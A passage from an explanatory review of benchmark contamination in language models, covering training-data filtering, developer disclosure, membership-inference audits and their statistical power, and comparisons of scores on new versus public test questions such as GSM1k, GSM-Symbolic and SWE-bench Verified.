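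For interpreting a test score, the share of benchmark questions with matches in the training data is more useful than the share of training data that a filter removes, which can make such leaks look negligible. With their combination of n-grams, embeddings and a judge, NVIDIA's developers removed 20,671 examples, or about 0.09% of their post-training data. These examples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6% of all those checked.

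Test questions can also leak into generated training data through the documents a model is given to work from. The *K2-Horizon* team had a model write texts based on web documents, and 0.017% of those texts matched a benchmark. This was the second-highest rate among the team's datasets, after 0.026% for its instruction-tuning data for reasoning. The matches in the generated texts could have come from the web documents or from the model's memory.

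Developers can search the source material for test questions before a model rewrites it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of machine translations into 36 languages and warns that text matching can miss translated test items. For a training comparison, the corpus's developers therefore filtered the English documents before translation, but they released the full corpus unfiltered. Searching the source material doesn't help if the model adds a test question from memory.

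Some generators also work from sample questions that resemble the test. Fan and colleagues used such samples, compared them with the test items by exact phrases, 5-grams and embeddings, and removed close matches. This makes the generator less likely to pass on test items, but the question bank still imitates the test's style and choice of topics. Training on that bank is therefore training on the test task, which searches for duplicates aren't designed to detect.

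A generator might pass on something about a test through text unrelated to it. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPQA questions and had it answer general instructions. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on those answers, and its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 26.3% to 31.3%. When the answers came from a model without the GPQA training, the smaller model's score didn't change.

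On a test of 198 questions, that gain is only ten more correct answers, and the starting score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The result on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is statistically stronger. The score was 57.3% when the generator had been trained on the benchmark's official training questions, compared with 49.2% when it had no benchmark training. Because the generator used the official training questions, Mansurov and colleagues treat the gain as transfer of task knowledge rather than contamination.

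The small Qwen model improved almost as much on ARC when it trained only on number sequences from the generator. The sequences contain no science, so the model may have picked up a general tendency that helps with multiple choice. Two Gemma models gained less than a point on ARC from either kind of text. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) found a similar leak among models that rank search results, when their teachers had trained on the test sets. These experiments make the route plausible, but there is still little evidence that it matters for question banks. A leak of this kind would be very hard to detect, because the bank itself would contain nothing that resembled the test.

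Most recent open projects still rely on string matching, even for generated material. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) removed 579 generated textbooks that shared 13-grams with benchmarks, but acknowledges that paraphrased questions could remain.

To estimate how much the overlap matters, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, searched their training data with n-grams and embeddings, removed the overlapping items from each benchmark and scored their small model again. The score changed by no more than 2.5 points on most benchmarks, and they conclude that contamination had a limited effect.

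This comparison can miss contamination even if the search finds every duplicate. When Olmo trained on duplicates of half the murder mysteries, its score rose by about 20 points on both halves. Removing the duplicated half from the test would have left the score almost unchanged, so the model would have appeared uncontaminated.

### What developers disclose

For most models, the public can't search the training data and has to rely on what the developer reports. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 30 models and found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Developers had released the training data for four of these, so anyone could measure the overlap, and had published their methods and statistics for the other five. Zhang and colleagues obtained new information about three more models by contacting the developers.

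A description of the method is less informative than the statistics, and developers mostly describe weak methods. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method named was a form of string matching, using n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens, except for a search by meaning that the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned without details.

Developers of leading models also describe their training data only in broad terms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 system card (a developer's account of a model's training and testing), describes a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Outsiders can't search a mix like this for test questions, or find out which tests were in the training data of the models that generated the synthetic part.

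Overlap statistics would not reveal every way a test can influence training. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) points out that a training configuration for one of NVIDIA's models used questions from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, to check progress during reinforcement learning. Developers also report LiveCodeBench results as a measure of ability. Those questions can affect which version of the model its developers keep, even if the model never trains on them.

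The *K2-Horizon* report discloses more, giving the number of matches and removed documents for each benchmark. But publishing training data can make a developer's model look more contaminated than others. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the copied ZebraLogic puzzles only because the Olmo team had published its data, and they warn readers not to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated. With closed models, outsiders have to look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour.

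## Inferring exposure from a model's behaviour

Someone who can't search a model's training data can still try to infer from the model's behaviour whether a particular text was in that data. This is called membership inference. Some methods need the probability the model gives each token of the text. Anyone can compute this for a model with published parameters, but a company that offers its model only through a chat service may not reveal it. Other methods need only the text the model writes.

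### Token probabilities

Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, so unusually high probabilities may be a sign that the model has seen it. The trouble is that some texts are easy for any model to predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to get round this by looking only at a text's least probable tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and training on the text should make even those more probable. Their score, Min-K%, is

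score = (1/E) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. The researchers set k to 20. In the screening item, "the people who come for screening" is fairly easy to predict, but the figures aren't. If a model gives the figures high probabilities, it may well have been trained on the item.

To test the method, Shi and colleagues added 200 items from each of four benchmarks to a collection of web text and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on it for one pass. They then measured how well the method separated these items from 200 unseen items from each benchmark. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Min-K% averaged 0.86, only slightly better than the 0.84 for a score based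 on all the tokens.

This was a favourable setting because the whole collection had only 27 million tokens. The result also depended on how strongly the model learned from each example. When the researchers cut the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) to a tenth, the AUC on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, tested detection at a more realistic scale. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model supervised training on 2.15 million questions with responses, then preference training on 260,000 pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. For each of four kinds of task at each stage, they compared 250 held-out examples with 250 the model had trained on. The best of 13 detection methods, a refinement of Min-K%, had an average AUC of 0.558. It averaged about 0.66 on the supervised data but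 was close to 0.5 on data from the other two stages.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, had found similarly weak results for pretraining data and suggested two reasons: models see a huge amount of text only once or a few times, and seen and unseen text are not clearly distinct. The second problem is probably worse for question banks, where a new item may share most of its wording with hundreds of others.

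Reinforcement learning is especially hard to detect because the model trains on its own responses, so the answers written in the question bank need not become more probable. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on part of MATH-500 and used the model's loss to distinguish those problems from the rest. This test had an AUC of 0.49 before training, 0.66 after one pass of supervised training and 0.91 after two. After reinforcement learning, the loss gave little sign of which problems the model had trained on, yet the model solved 17.0% of those and 8.8% of the others. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 16 points, so its size is uncertain, but training on test items can apparently raise a score without these methods detecting it.

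### Differences in date and style

A method can also seem to detect memorisation when it is detecting something else. Shi and colleagues built a second test from Wikipedia articles, using articles about events from before 2017 as the seen texts and articles about events from 2023 onwards as the unseen ones. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, but a method could do well on this test just by telling old events from new ones.

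Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easily older articles can be told from newer ones without using a language model. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the articles. With 5% of the newer articles mislabelled as older, it correctly identified 94.7% of the older ones. At the same error rate, the best published membership test identified 43.2%, and checking the dates mentioned in each article identified 52.3%.

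Min-K% also did almost as well when ChatGPT had paraphrased the articles. This could mean it detects memorised content even in new wording, but we would expect the same result if the score mainly reflected the age of the events.

Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight datasets they examined, including some whose creators had tried to make the two sets alike. Text can change measurably even within a month. Research papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a label used in submissions to a conference with a deadline that month.

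An auditor who compared a 2019 medical exam with a 2026 one would have the same problem. The model's training data may include far more text about the drugs and guidelines of 2019, which could make the older questions easier to predict even if none of them were in that data. Style has a similar effect, because short, formulaic questions are easier to predict than long patient histories.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether OLMo 2 models had seen a text in training. When seen and unseen texts were matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, the best AUC was 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two sets changed the AUC of some methods by as much as 0.42, enough to make a method that does no better than chance look excellent. Carefully selected mathematics data, such as GSM8K, was much easier to detect than other material,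 so audits of mathematics benchmarks may work better than the averages suggest.

### The order of a benchmark's items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that doesn't need a second set of texts. Benchmark items usually have no natural order, but the published file lists them in a particular order. A model that wasn't trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. Ten items can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, so a consistently higher probability for the published order is hard to explain unless the model was trained on it.

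The auditor joins the items into one long text in the published order and computes its probability under the model, then does the same for n shuffled versions. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model hasn't seen the file, is

p = (number of shuffled versions more probable than the published order + 1) / (n + 1)

With 99 shuffles, p can't go below 0.01, so the researchers also developed a version of the test that divides the file into blocks. For each block, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order, then tests whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This can give much smaller p-values with the same amount of computing.

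Differences in date and style cannot explain the order test's result because both sides of the comparison contain the same items. To check the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

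The researchers then audited several public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest evidence was for Mistral on a set of easy science questions (p = 0.001), but they considered even this result borderline because they had run so many tests.

The test can give false positives if the published order of the questions isn't random. It flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for a model trained only on biomedical research. Some of these files presumably group related questions together.

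The order test isn't well suited to question banks because developers usually shuffle their training examples and present each one separately. A model could therefore train on every item of a benchmark without seeing the published order.

### Completing a question from its beginning

A completion test needs only the model's written output. The auditor gives the model the first part of a test question and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

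In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to investigate the Qwen models that had done well on mathematics benchmarks. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 continued with a different problem.

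The table shows how often the models, given the first 60% of a problem's text, reproduced the rest exactly, and how often Qwen then gave the right answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completion | Llama 3.1 8B, exact completion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
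| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Llama's low scores show that the missing words are hard to guess. Qwen's scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model, show that Qwen isn't simply good at guessing how mathematics problems end. Qwen therefore very likely trained on many of the MATH-500 problems.

The result also depends on how much text the auditor hides. When given 80% of each problem, Qwen completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama completed 3, probably because competition problems often end in stock phrases.

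Completion rates don't show how much of Qwen's 72.2% score on the full MATH-500 problems came from memory. Wu and colleagues argue that memorised answers explain why Qwen's score rose during reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

Memorization may well have contributed to the rise, but the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Format also explains part of the rise. Before the training, Qwen scored 50.6% with its official chat template and 72.2% without it. The researchers acknowledge that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template, which is consistent with the earlier experiments that rewarded any readable answer.

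Later training can hide evidence that a model has seen a benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the problems exactly, while the post-trained version completed 7.4%. Yet both scored 74.0% on the full problems in the same setting. The post-trained model may still have memorized the problems but be less likely to complete their text, because developers train such models to respond to questions.

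A low completion rate is weak evidence that a chat model hasn't seen a benchmark. Score checks can be misleading too, because the advantage from a leak can fade and later return, as it did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments.

### How often audits are right

Auditors usually want to know about a whole benchmark rather than a single item. That should be easier, because a signal too weak to identify individual items can add up over hundreds of them, as *Excess Separability* (2026) explains. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that work on whole datasets across 25 models, and 201 of the 335 audit outcomes (60%) were correct.

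LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspected items with a reference set that the model wasn't trained on. It computes several membership scores for each item, then tests whether the suspected items as a group seem more likely than the reference set to have been in the training data. The method was right in 28 of 32 cases when both sets came from the same large text collection.

The method did worse on OLMo 2, where the reference sets were the benchmarks' official test questions. It correctly detected that the models had trained on GSM8K's training questions, but it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and the reading test DROP, which weren't in the training data. These errors occurred at all three model sizes and probably arose because official training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style.

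Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates a reference set by having a small model write new endings for the suspected texts. It then checks whether membership scores help a classifier tell real endings from generated ones. With 2,000 texts per set, a classifier could usually spot the generated endings from the words alone, and the method was right in only 12 of 32 cases. When the generator was trained on far more text, the method was right in 23, but few benchmarks contain that much text.

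The third method, CoDeC, adds another item from the same dataset to the prompt and measures whether the model becomes more or less confident about the original item. The added item usually raises confidence on unfamiliar material, but may not if the model already knows the dataset. CoDeC gave higher contamination scores to OLMo 2's pretraining sources than to benchmarks used only for evaluation, but it couldn't reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on.

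The results for medical models are the most relevant to question banks. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven of them on the training questions of two exam banks, MedMCQA and MedQA. LLM Dataset Inference detected MedMCQA in four of the models but missed MedQA in all seven.

The overall figure of 60% also depends on how many of the audited datasets were in the training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had the best record of the three on OLMo 2, with 13 of 18 correct, but it reported exposure only once. The other 12 correct results were for data the models hadn't seen, and a test that never reported exposure would have got those right too.

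### How much exposure an audit can detect

An audit's power is the probability that it detects contamination of a given extent when it is present. An audit may fail to detect MedQA contamination because its power is too low. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows how to estimate power before running an audit.

Suppose a membership score averages μ₀ on unseen items, with a standard deviation of σ, and μ₁ on seen items. The efficacy of the score is the distance between the averages in standard deviations:

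e = |μ₁ − μ₀| / σ

If a fraction a of the benchmark's m items was in the training data, the benchmark's average score should differ from μ₀ by a × |μ₁ − μ₀|, which equals aeσ. The average of m items also varies by chance, with a standard error of about σ/√m. Measured in standard errors, the shift is therefore

aeσ / (σ/√m) = ae√m

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports contamination when the average is at least 1.645 standard errors from μ₀ in the expected direction. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the expected shift has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.486 in total. The smallest fraction that the audit can detect with 80% power is thus

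a ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

With an efficacy of 0.5, an audit of 400 items can detect contamination if at least about 25% of the items were in the training data. With 10,000 items, the threshold falls to about 5%. With only the 30 problems from one year's AIME, it rises to about 91%.

An efficacy of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64 if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. That is close to the best method's result on supervised data in the *WildTrace* experiments. The method's overall average AUC of 0.558 corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.2. At that efficacy, an audit of 400 items could detect contamination only if it affected roughly 60% or more of them.

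These figures assume that the auditor knows μ₀ precisely. In practice, the auditor has to estimate it from n₀ comparable unseen items, so m in the formula becomes

effective m = 1 / (1/m + 1/n₀)

A large benchmark is little help to an auditor who has few unseen items to compare it with. With 250 unseen items and an efficacy of 0.5, the smallest detectable fraction rises from 25% to 40% for a 400-item benchmark, and from 5% to 32% for a 10,000-item one.

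The formula also assumes that training on some items leaves the scores of the others unchanged, which may not be true. If gains in token probability spread to untrained items, as Olmo's accuracy gains did on the murder mysteries, comparing seen and unseen items would not reveal exposure.

Shihab and colleagues then tested the formula and found that it underestimated how many items small audits need. They used it to choose sample sizes for 80% power in nine combinations of model and text source, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. The formula typically gave only about 60% of the items needed. The efficacy estimates held up fairly well on new data. The researchers suspect that the bell-curve approximation is inaccurate with so few items and that their test was stricter than the formula assumes, but they didn't separate these causes.

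They repaired the method by simulating the audit. They took items known to be seen or unseen, drew many artificial audits of a given size from the items' scores, and ran the actual test on each. They then confirmed the chosen size on a separate set of items, increasing it up to twofold if necessary. In eight of the nine combinations, this gave a power of between 78.5% and 92%, though the chosen size was sometimes up to twice what was necessary. In the ninth, the method produced no size, whereas the formula had given 22 items, which resulted in a power of 1%.

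The tests used small models and deliberately planted text, so the repaired method still needs testing on modern models. The formula remains useful for ruling out audits that have little chance of working. It is optimistic, so an audit that looks too weak by the formula probably is too weak.

Power also depends on how the test items entered the training data. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on four copies of each of 200 reading questions. Compared with clean training, exact copies separated seen items from unseen ones by about 1.0 standard deviations, and paraphrases by 0.7. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of this separation, so an audit for paraphrases would need about twice as many. They found no detectable effect when the training data contained only the answers or explanations.

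### What a positive or negative result supports

By Bayes' rule, the share of an audit's positives that are real depends on how common contamination is as well as on the test's error rates, as in medical screening. If an auditor checks 1,000 benchmarks, 100 of which are contaminated, using a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test flags 80 contaminated benchmarks and 45 clean ones, so 64% of the positives are real. If differences in date or style raise the false-alarm rate to 30%, the test flags 270 clean benchmarks, and only 23% of the positives are real.

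A positive result from token probabilities is evidence of exposure only if the seen and unseen sets are comparable. A useful check is whether a classifier can tell the sets apart from their text alone. Exact completions are stronger evidence when another model cannot produce them and the suspected model cannot complete newer questions. A positive order test is also stronger evidence if the published order is random.

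These results do not measure how much the exposure raised the model's score. Estimating that requires comparing scores, as ConStat does. The results also do not show whether the model learned the concept behind a question or only its wording.

A negative result is informative only if the audit had enough power. In the example with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, 10% of benchmarks are contaminated before the audit, and 2.3% of those that pass are. With 15% power, the figure is 9%, so passing would be almost no evidence that a benchmark is clean. An auditor who finds no contamination can reasonably say that exposure above a certain fraction is unlikely, but has to specify the fraction, the kind of exposure and the assumed efficacy.

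Outsiders usually can't measure how well an audit detects exposure in a closed model, because they would need items that they know the model has trained on. A negative audit of such a model therefore gives little reassurance, and Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that publicly searchable records of the training data remain the most reliable basis for claiming that a benchmark is clean.

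## Comparing scores on old and newly written questions

If researchers can't find out which questions a model has seen, they can test it on questions written after it was trained. If a model scores 80% on a public medical exam and 65% on a new exam of equal difficulty, something other than medical knowledge probably added about 15 points to the first score. The model may have memorised answers or been trained on questions in the same style, or its developer may have kept whichever version did best on the public exam. Unlike an audit of which questions the model has seen, this comparison estimates how much the public score is inflated, but it doesn't identify the cause.

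The argument fails if the old and new exams aren't equally hard. A harder new exam makes a model look overfitted when it isn't, and an easier one can hide a badly inflated score.

### Correcting for difficulty

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses other models to measure the difference in difficulty between the public test and the new one. It runs a set of reference models on both tests, works out which public score normally goes with a given score on the new test, and counts only the amount by which the tested model's public score exceeds that.

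| Model | New exam | Public exam |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 40% | 46% |
| Reference model B | 50% | 57% |
| Reference model C | 60% | 68% |
| Reference model D | 70% | 77% |
| Suspected model | 60% | 80% |

The suspected model scored 80% on the public exam and 60% on the new one, a gap of 20 points. Reference model C also scored 60% on the new exam but 68% on the public one, so the new exam is harder for models at this level. That difference in difficulty accounts for 8 of the 20 points, leaving an excess of 12.

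The correction can also make a gap larger. In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 72% on the public test and 60% on the new one, a gap of 12 points. Based on the reference models, a model that scores 60% on the new test should score only 37% on the public one, which is much harder, so the excess is 35 points.

In general,

excess = S_public − H(S_new)

where S_public and S_new are the model's two scores and H converts a score on the new test into the expected score on the public one. To estimate H, the researchers rank the reference models' scores on each test separately, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. They then repeat the calculation with many random resamples of the models and the questions to see whether chance could explain the excess.

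To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained two small models on half of each benchmark in various ways, which gave them 61 usable test cases. Using new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, ConStat detected 98% of the contaminated models. The best older detection method found 71%, even with help that a real auditor wouldn't have. ConStat's estimates also closely matched the true effect, measured as the difference between a model's scores on the half used in training and the other half.

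That definition of the true effect excludes any gain that spreads to the other half, as Olmo's gain did on the murder mysteries. If the comparison had used new mysteries of the same kind, ConStat would probably have found little or no excess.

A different benchmark of the same skill could reveal such a gain, but other differences between the tests can look like overfitting. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its result on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format caused the gap, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, whereas MathQA required it to give the letter of an option immediately.

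The result also depends on the reference models. If they have all overfitted to the public test, their inflated scores become the baseline, and ConStat measures only how far a model's score exceeds that baseline. The researchers therefore tested each reference model against the others and removed one, Mistral 7B, whose GSM8K score of 39% was about 8 points higher than expected.

### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of this kind. The researchers hired people to write GSM1k, 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems at a time, aimed for a set number of solution steps and used no language models. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with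 large numbers.

People who hadn't written any of the problems also helped check how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. When shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they correctly identified the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Overfitted models could still do mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

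A small gap doesn't show that a strong model never saw the test. Suppose a model can solve a share s of the problems unaided and has memorised the answers to a random share k. Its public score is then s + k(1 − s), which exceeds its score on new problems by

k(1 − s)

A model that has memorised the answers to 20% of the test problems gains 10 points if it could otherwise solve half of the test, but only 1 point if it could otherwise solve 95%. Zhang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for the leading models. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company carefully filtered the training data for that model alone.

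Memorisation probably explains some of the gaps. Models that gave the GSM8K test items a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, gave the items a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K items in their training data.

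The paper does not test whether the individual gaps are statistically significant. For a model that scores about 60% on sets of this size, the difference between its two scores has a 95% margin of error of roughly 4 points. The 8-point gaps are well outside that margin, but many smaller ones may be due to chance.

A statistically reliable gap could still come from a mismatch between the tests. *Excess Separability* notes that GSM1k may be harder in some respect that nobody matched, or that models may have overfitted to GSM8K's wording conventions without memorising any items. It proposes first checking whether a simple classifier can tell the two sets apart. The leading models' results are some evidence against hidden difficulty, though a small difference might not show in the scores of a model that solves nearly every problem.

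Researchers still use GSM1k. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models, which scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K, scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k, and attributes the drop to memorisation. It describes GSM1k as impossible to find in existing training data. That was true in 2024, but Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish the problems by June 2025, and models developed after publication may have been trained on them.

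### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then generated 50 variants of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning from their training data and could not reason logically.

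Variants in this design may still differ in difficulty from the original question, even though their solutions have the same steps. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov found in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the numbers differed. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example, the original problem has 62 toys and the variants have between 100 and 500, so the template can't produce the original question.

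Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models make mistakes when adding numbers of various sizes. From this they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in one question template right 82.1% of the time with larger numbers and 86.6% with more realistic ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop on GSM-Symbolic, from 88.0% to 82.1%. But it comes from only one template, and the same calculation for a Llama 3 model gave a difference of only 0.8 points.

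They also questioned whether most of the drops were real. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a general decline across the models taken together.

Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied between the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for one model. But if a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 independent problems has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone.

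In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models. Their analysis accounted for the 50 variants of a problem not being independent, since a model that fails one will probably fail others. Eight models showed a significant change, before any correction for testing 20 models. They confirmed that the variants contained larger numbers overall, and after they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

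In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared under every alternative prompt style that Długosz and colleagues tried, including prompts that asked for a short program instead of written arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only two models for which they could find no explanation except learned patterns.

These reanalyses weaken the original claim but don't show that the other models were free of overfitting. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of almost 8 points, so a real drop of 3 or 4 points could easily go undetected. Adding templates would have helped far more than adding variants of the same ones. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

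### The irrelevant kiwis

The largest drops in the GSM-Symbolic study came when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't meant to affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and Ivanova and colleagues agreed that every model did significantly worse.

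*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test in March 2026 on the older GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Since Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't published their altered questions, Opus wrote 945 new ones. The models' scores dropped by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the added clauses and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, scores dropped by at most 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

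Some of the rejected clauses clearly could affect the answer. In one, a review changed three of a basketball player's three-pointers to two-pointers. But a model, GPT-5.5, did the filtering, and it may have rejected clauses that confuse models but that a person would ignore. A second model kept 36% of the questions, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the drop in scores was still not significant. People should also check the clauses, but the original drops now look like much weaker evidence that models can't reason.

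### Questions with a date

Another approach is to use questions with known publication dates. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem appeared, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training data was collected. LiveBench, as Ulurmak and Kurban describe it, draws on recent sources and uses questions that evaluators can mark objectively. Each year's mathematics competitions also provide new problems.

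Testing a model on questions written after its training cut-off rules out exact copies of those questions in the training data, provided the cut-off date covers every stage of training. The data may still contain close equivalents, because people who write contest problems often reuse old ideas.

New questions may also be harder or easier than old ones, and scores on short exams depend a lot on chance. If a model scores about 50% on the AIME problems from each of two years, the difference between its scores has a 95% margin of error of about 25 points. A 20-point drop from the old problems to the new ones would not, by itself, be good evidence of overfitting. Comparing the model with reference models can correct for a harder exam, but reducing the margin of error requires more problems.

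New questions are particularly useful in subjects such as law, where public tests may have been available for years. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimates contamination on SARA, a test of tax law, and finds higher levels in newer models. The estimate is about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 94.9% of the questions about whether a conclusion follows from the law, compared with 85.7% for GPT-4.1. On questions that required calculating an amount, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% and GPT-4.1 scored 41%.

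Gemini 3 Pro is also newer and probably more capable, so its lead could come from ability, exposure or both. To find out, researchers could write new tax cases under the same statutes and see how much of the lead remains. As with the altered riddles, the new facts should change the answer, for example by making a different rule apply.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a real problem and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed the tasks, and it became a standard measure of progress.

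OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company had stopped reporting results on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the hidden tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

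One task is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gives that name. A programmer could write a good fix and fail because they named the function something else, while a model that remembers the original code would have a better chance of passing.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` option that wasn't specified in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the option and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

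OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out anything they had memorized. GPT-5.2 described the fix for one task and wrote the key line of code exactly, after seeing only part of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of both the problem and the fix. Because GPT-5 had the correct fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them, and staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

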